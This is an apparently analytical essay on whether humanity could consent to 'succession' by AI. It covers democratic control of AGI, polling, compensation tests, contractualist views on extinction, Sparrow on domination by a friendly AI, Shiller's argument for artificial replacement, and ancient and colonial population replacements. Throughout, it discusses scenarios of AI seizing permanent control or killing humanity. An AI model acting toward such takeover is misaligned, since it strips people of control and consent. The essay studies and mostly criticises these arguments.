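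OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to determine when a model has reached a limit. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the proposal to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Perplexity could help companies agree on when to slow down, but it doesn't measure whether the public wants the model at all.

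Company executives made these decisions, mainly for safety and security reasons, and none was a vote on succession. A world that developed AI at half the speed could still end up under its permanent control. But decisions about AI development may be hard to separate from the decision about succession. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that every plan its author knows of for a world with superintelligence lets AIs take charge, is at least as bad, or would collapse. The only alternative he sees is not to build superintelligence. He can't be sure, because nobody has tried to control one. But if he is right, a decision to build superintelligence is in effect a decision for succession, and the public should be able to make it before anyone starts building.

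### A green light from the public

The first farmers could not have consulted each other about farming even if they had foreseen its results. People today can hold referendums, run polls in almost any country, and follow a debate on their phones. Altman says that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

*AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal 2024; dated March 2023 on its cover) makes the best-known case for asking the public first. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alex Pascal advised President Biden on domestic policy. They argue that AGI is not inevitable, and that a few people at very few companies are making a choice that would affect everybody. Public debate has mostly been about guardrails, the rules for building AGI safely. Lazar and Pascal want a democratic green light, in which people first decide whether they want AGI at all.

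Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave is accepting inputs, because it chooses the question and decides what to do with the answers. People have control only if they can set the agenda and refuse the project. By this standard, a public debate about where to set OpenAI's perplexity limits would be an input unless people could also reject the whole project. Lazar and Pascal say the public would probably also need its own well-funded AI developer to keep control, because otherwise investors' interests will decide what companies do.

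A public that approved of AGI because it wanted better medicine would still not have consented to succession. Lazar and Pascal fear that people would gradually let a capable AGI make their rules and then set their priorities, ending democracy without deciding to. They don't think building controllable systems is enough to prevent this, because decades of research on automation show that people who supervise machines often fail to step in when it matters.

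The weak point in Lazar and Pascal's case is their claim that it is "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue AGI on their own. Companies have launched many products that changed everyone's lives, including the smartphone, and few people think each one needed a national vote. Lazar and Pascal need to show how AGI differs from the smartphone. The prospect that people could permanently lose the power to govern themselves is a better candidate for that difference than the size of AGI's effects.

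The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and public figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

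The statement doesn't specify how to measure public buy-in or whose buy-in would count, so a government could claim to have it after a favorable poll. But both conditions have to hold, so public enthusiasm could not make up for a lack of safety. One of the conditions is that people could control the superintelligence, so even a public that fully approved on these terms would not have agreed to hand over control.

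### What polls have asked

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast development with little regulation. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. But the institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it chose the questions, and the 64 percent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would welcome it once it was proven safe.

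In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The Pew Research Center asks a vaguer question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, the reverse, or equally both. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* cites a 2026 Pew report in which half of American adults were more concerned and 10 percent were more excited. Pew had found the same percentages among 5,023 adults in June 2025.

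Truthdig concludes from a question about feelings that people would probably end the building of ever more powerful AI if they could vote on it, which is a big leap. Masley points out in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, and that more people say AI helps than hurts with most of their uses for it. Yet Americans also think that AI is more likely to make society worse. These views are consistent, just as the villagers whose shop closed could truthfully have said that the supermarket saved them money and that the village was worse off.

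These polls suggest that most Americans want AI developers to move more slowly and carefully, and probably also that few would accept succession. But Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity, and none of the questions mentioned being replaced. To get useful answers about succession, pollsters would have to specify which form they mean, because people may feel very differently about dying out over several centuries and about living in comfort under machines that they can't remove.

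### Objections to asking

Hanson fears that the public would veto progress, and the worry in Townhall is that people wouldn't understand what they were voting on. People answer polls about superintelligence without having thought about it much, but they can learn. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and asked a panel of residents to study them. The panel included a nurse, an engineer and a man who sold heating oil. After hearing months of evidence from scientists on both sides, the panel recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

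The Cambridge panel had an easier job than a panel on superintelligence would, because it was judging specific experiments in specific buildings. Experts on AI disagree about almost every important question. But ignorance is a weak reason for going ahead without asking people. If they can't understand what they would be agreeing to, they can't give actual consent, so a developer who needs their consent doesn't have it.

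Masley worries that a majority would use its vote to run other people's lives. He imagines a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim, where everyone votes on every new building. The Muslims would probably never get a mosque. He thinks some opponents of AI treat people who like chatbots the same way, as if their wishes didn't count. This is a good reason not to ban chatbots by majority vote.

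It is a poor defence of succession, and Masley doesn't offer it as one. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and he worries about AI imposing existential risks that citizens never agreed to. The Catholics can go on being Catholic after a mosque is built, but nobody could go on as before after succession. If a few companies brought it about, they would be a minority overriding the majority.

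Patients who might die waiting for a cure are a minority with a better claim, because a healthy majority could vote for delay and lose little by it.

The world has roughly 5.7 billion adults. If 90 percent of them voted to hand permanent control to AI, about 570 million would have refused, which is more than the population of the European Union. They could never campaign to reverse the result, and children would have had no vote.

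It is also unclear who would organize the vote. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many member governments were never freely elected. Companies have done no better. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, but according to Truthdig, this never happened.

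Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, spent years trying to bring outsiders into its decisions. In an interview that Masley quotes, Suleyman describes how Google set up a nine-member ethics board after two years of work, with no power to block anything. Critics objected to one member's remarks about gay and transgender people, other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman concludes that people have to learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with. Masley has no interest in what the Taliban thinks a chatbot should say, but says he would "circle back" if AI ever came to run all of society.

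According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, Amodei thinks governments, society, companies and individuals should share decisions about how much AI does on its own, depending on the application. That works well for driverless cars, which one city can allow and another can ban, but not for a permanent transfer of control, which would happen once and bind everyone.

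If nobody can speak for humanity, nobody can agree to succession on its behalf. A successionist may conclude instead that nobody has to ask humanity. Sutton starts from the same fact, that humanity has no unified point of view, and takes it to mean that nobody can prevent succession. Even if he is right, succession would still lack humanity's consent. If a hundred cousins inherit a house and are too disorganized to hold a meeting, one of them may get away with selling it, but he still has no right to.

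## What changes when the affected population itself comes to an end?

Farming, factories and the internet changed how people lived, but humanity survived. People harmed by these changes, or their children, sometimes got something back. If AI systems killed everyone or humanity died out, there would be nobody left to compensate.

A successionist can fairly point out that every population ends. Almost everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years whatever happens with AI, and some past changes destroyed whole peoples. But the mill workers of 1800 left children and grandchildren, who wore the cheaper cloth, saw wages rise and campaigned for the vote. A weaver who lost his living might have accepted the power loom for his grandchildren's sake, but he wouldn't have had that reason if he was going to have no grandchildren.

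People also have to be alive to get redress. In 1942 the US government began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. In 1988 Congress apologized and offered $20,000 to each survivor, and about 82,000 people collected it. Most of the others had died before the apology, and their families got nothing. Even living victims need enough power to press their claims. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

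### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Economists often judge a change that helps some people and hurts others by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939. In Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose power looms save 1,000 shirt buyers £1 a year each and cost ten weavers £30 a year each. The buyers gain £1,000 a year in total and the weavers lose £300, so the buyers could cover the weavers' loss and still be £700 ahead.

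The change passes this test even if the buyers pay nothing. Kaldor thought that whether they should pay was a political question. Hicks later argued that if a society keeps making changes that pass, most people will probably gain from enough of them to eventually come out ahead. A weaver who is harmed by the loom, for example, gains from the railway and the vaccine. This is a reasonable defence of many economic reforms, but it assumes that the losers, or at least their families, will be there for the next change.

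Kaldor's test stops working when the loss is death. Suppose ten people on an island own £1 million each, and AI systems could make £100 million from the island if those people were dead. Most of the islanders would refuse any sum as compensation for being killed, since they couldn't spend it. The AIs therefore can't compensate them, and the change fails the test.

Under Hicks's version, a change is an improvement if the losers could not pay the winners to call it off. The islanders have only £10 million in total and the AIs would gain £100 million, so the killing counts as an improvement. The two versions differ so sharply because people can refuse any amount of money but can offer only what they own. An accountant who counted only those still there a year later would find a gain of £100 million and no losers.

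Paying people in advance doesn't solve the problem if they die before they can spend the money. Miners and deep-sea divers accept extra pay for dangerous work, but they expect to survive it. Advance payment makes more sense if humanity dies out slowly, because the last generations could enjoy the money. People who survived under AI control or merged with machines could also share in the gains, so in those cases the objection has to be about something other than unpaid compensation.

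### Killing and the complaints of the living

Killing everyone would wrong each person as a murder wrongs its victim. It is harder to say what else is wrong with extinction. In 2017 the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns examined this question using contractualism, the view that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. She considered four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause living people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically.

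In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?", Elizabeth Finneron-Burns concluded that a contractualist can object only to the harm extinction does to living people, which includes pain, death and trauma. Someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to object. Civilization has none either, because it isn't a person, though people can object to losing it if that makes their own lives worse.

Contractualists usually compare complaints one person at a time instead of adding them together, so a successionist could not justify murdering even one person by creating a trillion happy AIs. But contractualism also implies that extinction might wrong nobody if it happened without early deaths, pain or distress.

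*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) disputes the assumption that people who might have existed have no claims. It draws on Parfit's suggestion that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. If this is right, extinction may wrong the unborn too. But successionists could say the same about AIs that might have existed, and computers could perhaps support far more minds than the number of people the Earth could feed. So the argument helps explain why an empty universe would be bad, but it gives no special reason to protect humans.

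A defender of rapid AI development might also argue that the risk is justified for each living person because AI could lengthen their lives. Suppose rapid development has a 60 percent chance of giving everyone thirty extra years and a 40 percent chance of killing everyone immediately. A woman of eighty who would otherwise live nine more years can expect 0.6 × 39 = 23.4 years, so she gains. A man of twenty-five who would otherwise live fifty-seven more years can expect 0.6 × 87 = 52.2 years, so he loses. She might reasonably take the gamble for herself, but she has no right to accept it on his behalf.

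If the chance of death were only 5 percent, both of them would gain on average, and the case for going ahead would be much stronger. But this is an argument for taking a risk to help people. It doesn't justify a plan to replace them, because people who are certain to be killed can't expect thirty extra years.

### Kind masters

People who lost control to AI could be far richer than they are now. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of intelligent machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we shouldn't want to be pets, because even a kind owner's pet is free to run around only while the owner permits it.

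Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. In this theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests. Someone can therefore be dominated even if nobody ever interferes with them. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still dominated, because the master could change his mind at any time.

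Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool for carrying out people's decisions, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can check it as well as argue with it. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening, whereas people commonly fear that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. If so, on Sparrow's view, even a friendly AI that interfered only for our good, or only after asking us what we wanted, would leave us unfree.

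Sparrow argues that an AI able to harm people if it wanted to would still dominate them, even if it were designed never to want to. People would be free only if the AI were unable to turn against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent could also backfire if it had misunderstood what was good for us.

Under this standard, a man isn't a slave just because his friend is strong enough to break his arm. The police would arrest the friend and a court would punish him, so the man doesn't depend only on his friend's goodwill. If AI systems controlled the police and the courts as well, people would have no such protection.

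Sparrow's argument is weaker for people who value other things more than freedom. A father whose children are dying of malaria might accept AI rule if it would save them. Sparrow admits that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he regards the prospect as a threat. Even then, the father could agree only for himself and, at most, for his children while they are young. If AI rule were permanent, his great-grandchildren would live under it without having agreed to it.

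### If people stop having children

If people freely chose to have fewer children and each generation were half the size of the one before, humanity would shrink from 8.2 billion to its last person after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. On Finneron-Burns's view, it is hard to find anyone who would have been wronged, because each couple had the right to decide whether to have children, and children who never exist can't be wronged.

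The last people might have a complaint, because they could be lonely and have nobody to look after them, though machines might provide the care and some of the company. The complaint would be much more serious if someone had secretly made people infertile, or had designed AI companions to discourage them from having families. People would then have gone without children because of someone else's plan, even if they never found out.

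The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives another reason why the last generations might suffer. In his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile and nobody has been born for twenty-five years. The infertility doesn't shorten anyone's life, yet Scheffler thinks many people would stop seeing much point in what they do.

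Someone looking for a cure for cancer might give up if humanity were about to end, since the work could take decades and there would soon be no patients. Scheffler suspects that people would also lose interest in writing novels or studying history, and perhaps in some everyday pleasures. We already know that everyone now alive will die, and that knowledge doesn't affect us this way. He infers that, in some respects, the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own.

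If Scheffler is right, the end of humanity would harm living people, and a contractualist could count that harm. But his claim is a prediction about how people would react, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, replying in the same book, thought music, friendship and intellectual work would keep much of their value. Scheffler's argument also applies to some kinds of extinction better than others. If everyone died suddenly and without warning, nobody would have time to lose their sense of purpose. In a thousand-year decline, people might notice little until the last few generations.

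AI successors might also change how people felt about humanity's end. A mathematician could leave her proofs to machines that would understand and extend them, but those machines would have no use for a cancer researcher's cure. A composer might be glad of an audience of machines or might find the idea absurd. Sutton wants people to regard AIs as their offspring, and anyone who sincerely did would lose much less. But a successionist can't assume that everyone feels this way.

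Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, would have objected even if the last people were perfectly content. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), he argued that modern technology had changed ethics, because no earlier ethics had needed to consider whether humanity would continue to exist. This is an early answer to the precedent argument. If he is right, the rules people used to judge ploughs and looms may not help us judge the replacement of humanity, because those who made the rules never had to think about it.

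Jonas set out his rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works* (2004) quotes a version that requires people to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes a stricter version that forbids ever gambling with "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

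Jonas knew that every important decision risks other people's interests, because nobody can foresee all the consequences. He thought a statesman might even risk his nation's existence to prevent something terrible, though not to make a good situation better. But he held that nobody may risk the existence of humanity as a whole. Future people can't agree to that risk, and Jonas thought their agreement would make no difference anyway. He allowed that an individual may sometimes have a right to suicide but denied that humanity ever does, so in his view even unanimous consent would not make extinction permissible.

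This is the strongest objection to succession, but it is difficult to say whom the duty is owed to if everyone alive is happy to let humanity end. Jonas answers that people are capable of responsibility, and that their first responsibility is to make sure that beings capable of it continue to exist. His model is a newborn baby, whose helplessness obviously obliges someone to look after it. The example shows that we have to care for children who exist, but it is much less clear that we have to go on having them. A successionist could add that an AI capable of responsibility would meet Jonas's demand, unless something about being human matters for its own sake.

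His rule is also too strict if it forbids any chance of extinction, since every policy on AI, including refusing to build it, carries some chance. His remarks about the statesman suggest a more workable rule, that people may risk humanity's existence only to avoid a greater danger to it. This might allow AI research that would help prevent a deadly pandemic. It would rule out replacing humanity on the grounds that machines might make better use of the universe.

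### Has a merged population ended?

If people gradually merged with machines, it might be unclear whether humanity had ended. The answer depends partly on what "humanity" means. If it means only the species *Homo sapiens*, humanity survives as long as enough members do. But in *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everybody's ability to reason. The species would survive, but nobody could write a song or make a scientific discovery, and she thinks humanity would have ended.

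Perhaps humanity consists of what people can do, such as reasoning, making art and forming relationships, in which case machines could carry it on without human bodies. Bostrom's broad definition allows for this, and the philosopher Toby Ord would count any new moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity. Finneron-Burns notes that such views make it hard to explain why the loss of human beings themselves would matter.

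She prefers to define humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would end if everyone uploaded their minds to computers, even if the uploads did everything that people do now. To explain why bodies matter, she uses Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. From the universe's point of view, it may not matter who writes the symphonies, but we feel a kinship with our own species. Sauchelli leaves more room for successors. If some AIs could count as "some of us", a future in which only superintelligent AIs survive might not always count as our extinction.

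For consent, though, what happens to the people affected matters more than what we call their species. Suppose a teacher replaces her brain with electronic parts over thirty years. She still remembers her pupils and can sue the company that sold her the parts. Even if humanity has ended by Finneron-Burns's definition, she can still complain or say that she is satisfied. This assumes that she is the same person after the replacement, which philosophers dispute.

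*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) treats such questions as a matter of degree. It proposes that a person or an AI should judge an outcome by multiplying each being's wellbeing by its connectedness, roughly how much of one's own identity that being carries, and adding up the results. An egoist gives herself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone 1 and so would accept being replaced by anything slightly happier. Hendrycks thinks the right answer lies between the two.

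Suppose the teacher's wellbeing is 10. If merging triples her wellbeing but preserves only 80 percent of what makes her who she is, the result is 0.8 × 30 = 24, which is better than 10. If an AI with a wellbeing of 100 replaces her but carries only 2 percent of her identity, the result is 0.02 × 100 = 2. A thousand identical copies of that AI would make no difference, because Hendrycks divides the credit for any piece of her identity among everyone who carries it. At 2 percent, replacing her would be the better outcome only if the AI's wellbeing were more than fifty times hers.

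These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure what makes someone who they are. But Hendrycks's approach explains why a person could welcome a merger and still not want to be replaced by a happier stranger. It doesn't address what other people may do to her. Even if merging scored 24, nobody would be entitled to force her to merge.

### Shiller's case for better-off successors

Successionists often say that the machines would have better lives than we do. The philosopher Derek Shiller developed this into a full argument in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we could leave out many of our faults. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, not to be happy, so we age, fall ill and treat each other cruelly. Shiller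 sees no reason to build creatures that do the same.

Shiller begins with a principle that many people accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, it is wrong to get rich by heating the planet, even if doing so changes who will be born. He argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we ought to greatly improve the lives of future generations if we can do so by giving up comparatively little.

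Shiller supports this step with Parfit's non-identity problem. The polluting policy seems to be worse for nobody in particular, so he infers that it must be bad because it leads to less wellbeing than we could have brought about. The same is true of failing to create happier beings. He adds that most large policies bring future people both benefits and harms. If we had to avoid the harms but had no reason to provide the benefits, we might have to reject policies that were good overall.

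Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support artificial lives that are much better, and perhaps many more of them. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu has argued that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. Shiller extends this to humanity as a whole and sees no moral difference between a child made of flesh and one made of silicon. He concludes that once we can create such beings, we should arrange for our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

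He replies to three objections. The first is that hardship gives life depth. He says designers could give artificial beings whatever hardships were good for them, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount. The second is that we should use medicine to improve humans instead. He thinks it would probably be easier to design new creatures than to repair old ones, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans are valuable for the diversity they add. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

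The argument's weakest step is the move from not harming future people to creating happier ones. A child born on an overheated planet can complain that earlier generations left her without clean water, even though she wouldn't otherwise exist, because everyone who exists needs water. But an AI that nobody ever builds can't complain. So we can have a duty not to pollute without having a duty to create the happiest possible beings. We can also weigh a policy's benefits and harms for the people who will live under it without counting beings who will never exist.

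Shiller's reasoning also has implications that few people would accept. It seems to imply that a poor and unhappy nation should stop having children if a happier nation could make better use of its land. Shiller mentions a more extreme conclusion, that we should eradicate all animal life to make room for artificial creatures, and considers it about as plausible as his main one. He could reply that the happier nation should help the poor one instead, but we could likewise help people instead of replacing them with AI, even if helping them uses more resources.

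Scheffler's argument raises a different problem for Shiller, who wants us to act only if we would lose comparatively little. Shiller thinks the last people need not despair, since they would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. But if Scheffler is right about how much we depend on later generations, their company might not be enough.

Finneron-Burns replies that it matters to us that humans carry on. Shiller regards this attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. The comparison is unfair in one respect. Racism is wrong partly because it treats existing people badly, while a couple who want a human child rather than an artificial one treat nobody badly. The comparison becomes fairer once artificial people exist, because someone could then use a preference for humans to excuse cruelty to artificial people.

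It may also be possible to create successors without replacing anyone. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed artificial successors as insurance in case a disaster such as runaway climate change or a pandemic wipes humanity out. Their critic Erler thinks it would be more useful to prevent extinction. *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), their reply to him, maintains that people can do both. Such successors would take over only after humans had died out, so they could have good lives without depriving any human of one.

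### Can a benefit to AIs replace people's consent?

Shiller says that his argument doesn't justify forcing replacement on living people or require anyone to kill themselves. He has in mind a final generation that chooses to have artificial children, or a human population that gradually shrinks. He accepts that a right to make our own reproductive decisions may allow people to keep having human children, and claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some other successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people, and cites Faggella's work as an example.

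A less cautious successionist could point out that governments sometimes override people's refusal for the benefit of others. If a new railway has to go through someone's house, the state can force him to sell. But it normally has to pay him, he can challenge the decision in court, and he can live somewhere else and use the railway. The state could not justify killing him to make room for the railway by pointing to how many passengers would benefit.

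The passengers also exist already, and some of them may badly need the railway. The AIs that would benefit from succession mostly don't exist yet, and if we decide not to create them, they will have lost nothing. Once AIs with lives of their own exist, they may have strong claims on us, perhaps to energy, to legal protection or to be left alone. These claims could require people to share much of what they have, but not to die or to accept permanent AI rule.

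Shiller's argument is much more useful for persuading people to agree than for overriding their refusal. Suppose a hospital wants an old woman to leave it her house. The number of patients it could treat there is a good reason for her to agree, but it doesn't justify forging her signature on a will if she refuses.

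## Have populations been replaced before, by other peoples or by their own descendants?

Newcomers have taken over inhabited land before, as Shiller's happier machines would. Whole peoples have vanished, and each generation replaces the last. If these cases count as precedents for AI succession, defenders of the precedent argument have much closer comparisons than ploughs and modems, and AI succession would not be the first change to end the population it affected.

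### Britain and Denmark

Archaeologists long disagreed about whether new kinds of pottery and burial spread across ancient Europe because people moved or because they copied their neighbours. DNA from skeletons has settled many of these disputes, because it carries evidence of where people's ancestors came from, even if the people themselves never moved.

Around 2450 BC, bell-shaped pots called Beakers reached Britain from continental Europe, along with a new way of burying the dead. *The Beaker Phenomenon and the Genomic Transformation of Northwest Europe* (Olalde, Brace and colleagues, 2018) reports on DNA from 155 people who lived in Britain between 4000 and 800 BC. The researchers modelled the later people's ancestry as a mixture of earlier British farmers and Beaker users from the continent. By about 1500 BC, at least 90 percent of it (±2 percentage points) came from the continent. None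 of the 33 earlier men tested carried one type of Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, but more than 90 percent of the 52 later men did. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) puts the replacement at 90 to 100 percent.

The farmers who, according to Graeber and Wengrow, chose to give up cereals belonged to the earlier population. Newcomers began to replace their descendants less than a thousand years after that choice.

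Denmark's population was largely replaced twice. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, studied 100 skeletons spanning 7,300 years. For the first 4,500 years, the foragers changed their tools several times but stayed genetically much the same. Farmers arrived around 3900 BC, and the foragers nearly disappeared. Only some of the later farmers had any ancestry from them, and it was usually less than 10 percent. About a thousand years after the farmers arrived, people with ancestors from the steppe north of the Black Sea largely replaced them. From then on, people in Denmark got only 3 to 18 percent of their ancestry from Scandinavia's earlier farmers.

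Such figures only show who left descendants. A massacre can produce them, but so can a small difference in birth and death rates. Suppose 9,000 locals share an island with 1,000 newcomers, and the two groups never intermarry or kill anyone. The locals' numbers shrink by half a percent a year, while the newcomers' grow by half a percent. A village of 200 locals would lose about one person a year, which hardly anyone would notice. After about 440 years there would be roughly 1,000 locals and 9,000 newcomers.

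Armit and Reich (2021), who worked on the British study, explain in *The return of the Beaker Folk?* why Britain's population may have changed without a violent invasion. Archaeologists have found no mass graves or battle sites from the period, and no rise in violent injuries. People in Britain grew very little grain between about 2900 and 2450 BC, which suggests there weren't many of them and the newcomers could find unused land. The newcomers included women as well as men, and they soon had children with the locals.

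Disease may have emptied some of the land. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* reports traces of plague in at least 17 percent of 108 people from Scandinavian tombs, with three waves of infection in about 120 years. According to *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, people from southern France and Iberia had largely replaced the builders of one tomb near Paris by 2900 BC, around the time populations were falling across much of Europe. Researchers still disagree about whether plague caused that fall. *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* finds that newcomers replaced most of the population of Orkney, off the north coast of Scotland, but that the local farmers' male lines persisted, which is hard to explain if invaders killed the men.

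This doesn't show that the replacements were peaceful. Allentoft and colleagues say they don't know how the Danish foragers disappeared, and that archaeologists have found signs of violence from when the steppe people arrived. Newcomers can also destroy a community without killing anyone, by taking the best land and leaving the locals with too little to raise many children.

Nobody can therefore judge the precedent that a successionist cites in ancient Britain. If the newcomers settled in empty valleys and had large families, they may have wronged no one, but they also did nothing much like killing or overpowering a population. If they murdered the farmers or drove them off, they wronged those farmers, even though it happened four thousand years ago.

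### Tasmania

British colonists settled in Tasmania in 1803. Estimates of the Aboriginal population at that time range from about 3,000 to 10,000. Over the next thirty years, colonists turned hunting grounds into sheep pasture, sealers abducted women, and new diseases spread. The Black War, fought from the mid-1820s to 1832, killed more than 200 colonists and some 600 to 900 Aboriginal people.

The governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line to drive Aboriginal people out of the settled districts. George Augustus Robinson, who worked for the government, then persuaded most of the survivors to move to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast. The colony fed and housed them there, gave them European names and taught them Christianity. Most of them died, and only 47 were alive when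 the settlement closed in 1847.

Some of them believed they had made an agreement. In 1846 eight men from the settlement petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they weren't prisoners, had freely given up their country to Arthur after defending themselves, and had kept their side of the agreement. A war had killed many of their relatives and they had nowhere safe to stay, so few people would call this consent, but they could at least hold the government to its promises.

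When Truganini died in 1876, many people wrongly described her as the last Aboriginal Tasmanian. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who had eleven children, lived until 1905, and many other families descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait. In the 2016 census, about 23,600 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, though how many have Tasmanian ancestry is disputed. The false belief that nobody had survived was harmful, because people who are thought not to exist can't claim anything. The community has reconstructed a language, palawa kani, from old records, and has campaigned successfully for the return of some land.

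In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells used Tasmania as a precedent for Martians with superior minds and machines trying to take the Earth from humanity. He told readers to remember what European settlers had done to the Tasmanians before judging the Martians too harshly. He meant the comparison as a criticism of the settlers, and it doesn't excuse the Martians. Wells also wrongly believed that the Tasmanians had died out.

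The known cases in which one people removed another, such as Tasmania and the removal of the Cherokee, are among the most widely condemned events in history, and people know little about most of the cases they don't condemn. This is a problem for a successionist who cites such cases as precedents.

Successionists can reply that people condemn the killing and the theft, and that replacement without either would be acceptable. This distinction is fair and may well cover a humanity that freely stopped having children. But a violent succession would still have no respectable precedent, and the distinction does little to justify loss of control. The people on Flinders Island had food, houses and teachers, but hardly anyone thinks that made up for losing their country.

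All these replacements left other humans alive. That didn't lessen the crime against the Tasmanians whom settlers shot, but because newcomers and locals were both human, some locals could join the newcomers. A man of forager ancestry at Dragsholm in Denmark, for example, ate a farmer's diet and was buried with farmers' goods. In Britain and Tasmania, part of the older population survived through descendants of mixed ancestry. Later generations could also condemn what the newcomers had done and, in Tasmania, return some of the land. If AI killed everyone, no one could join the successors or have children with them, and any later regret would have to come from the AI.

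The Neanderthals are the nearest thing to an exception. Sutton asked Patel whether we might be like the Neanderthals who gave rise to *Homo sapiens*, but the Neanderthals were a separate branch of humans and didn't give rise to our species. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into Europe, and most people outside Africa get roughly 2 percent of their DNA from them. Nobody knows whether our ancestors killed them, took their food or mostly absorbed them, so their replacement is as hard to judge as that of the ancient Britons.

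### Hanson on our own descendants

Every generation also replaces the one before it, usually without violence, and hardly anyone calls that a crime. Robin Hanson builds on this in the 2023 post where he imagined people voting against progress, arguing that our descendants would be strangers to us even if nobody ever built advanced AI.

Hanson assumes that human cultures are very plastic, as anthropologists have shown, and that over the past 100,000 years they have changed greatly, at rates that roughly followed changes in technology and the economy. He also assumes that in the next century or so, technology and the economy will probably start to change more than fifty times as fast as they do now. At fifty times the present speed, a woman of seventy would have lived through the equivalent of 3,500 years of change at today's rate. Hanson concludes that our descendants will probably soon have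 very different values from ours. If this happens soon enough, many of us will still be alive, and those descendants will be more powerful than we are.

Hanson compares these descendants with the AI that many people fear most, one that suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He sees three main differences. People make descendants through sex and parenting instead of metal and mathematics, but he doubts that this matters much. The AI would change much faster, though he finds such speed implausible. And a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of humans it no longer needed. He admits that even human descendants might not let the old retire in peace on their investments.

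The first two assumptions are reasonable as rough generalizations, although there are limits to how much cultures vary. Parents nearly everywhere love their children, for example. The third assumption is the weakest because it depends on a kind of long-run growth forecast that history gives little evidence for. It is also hard to see what could make human society change fifty times faster without advanced AI, since people would still take about twenty years to grow up. Hanson's argument may therefore need AI after all.

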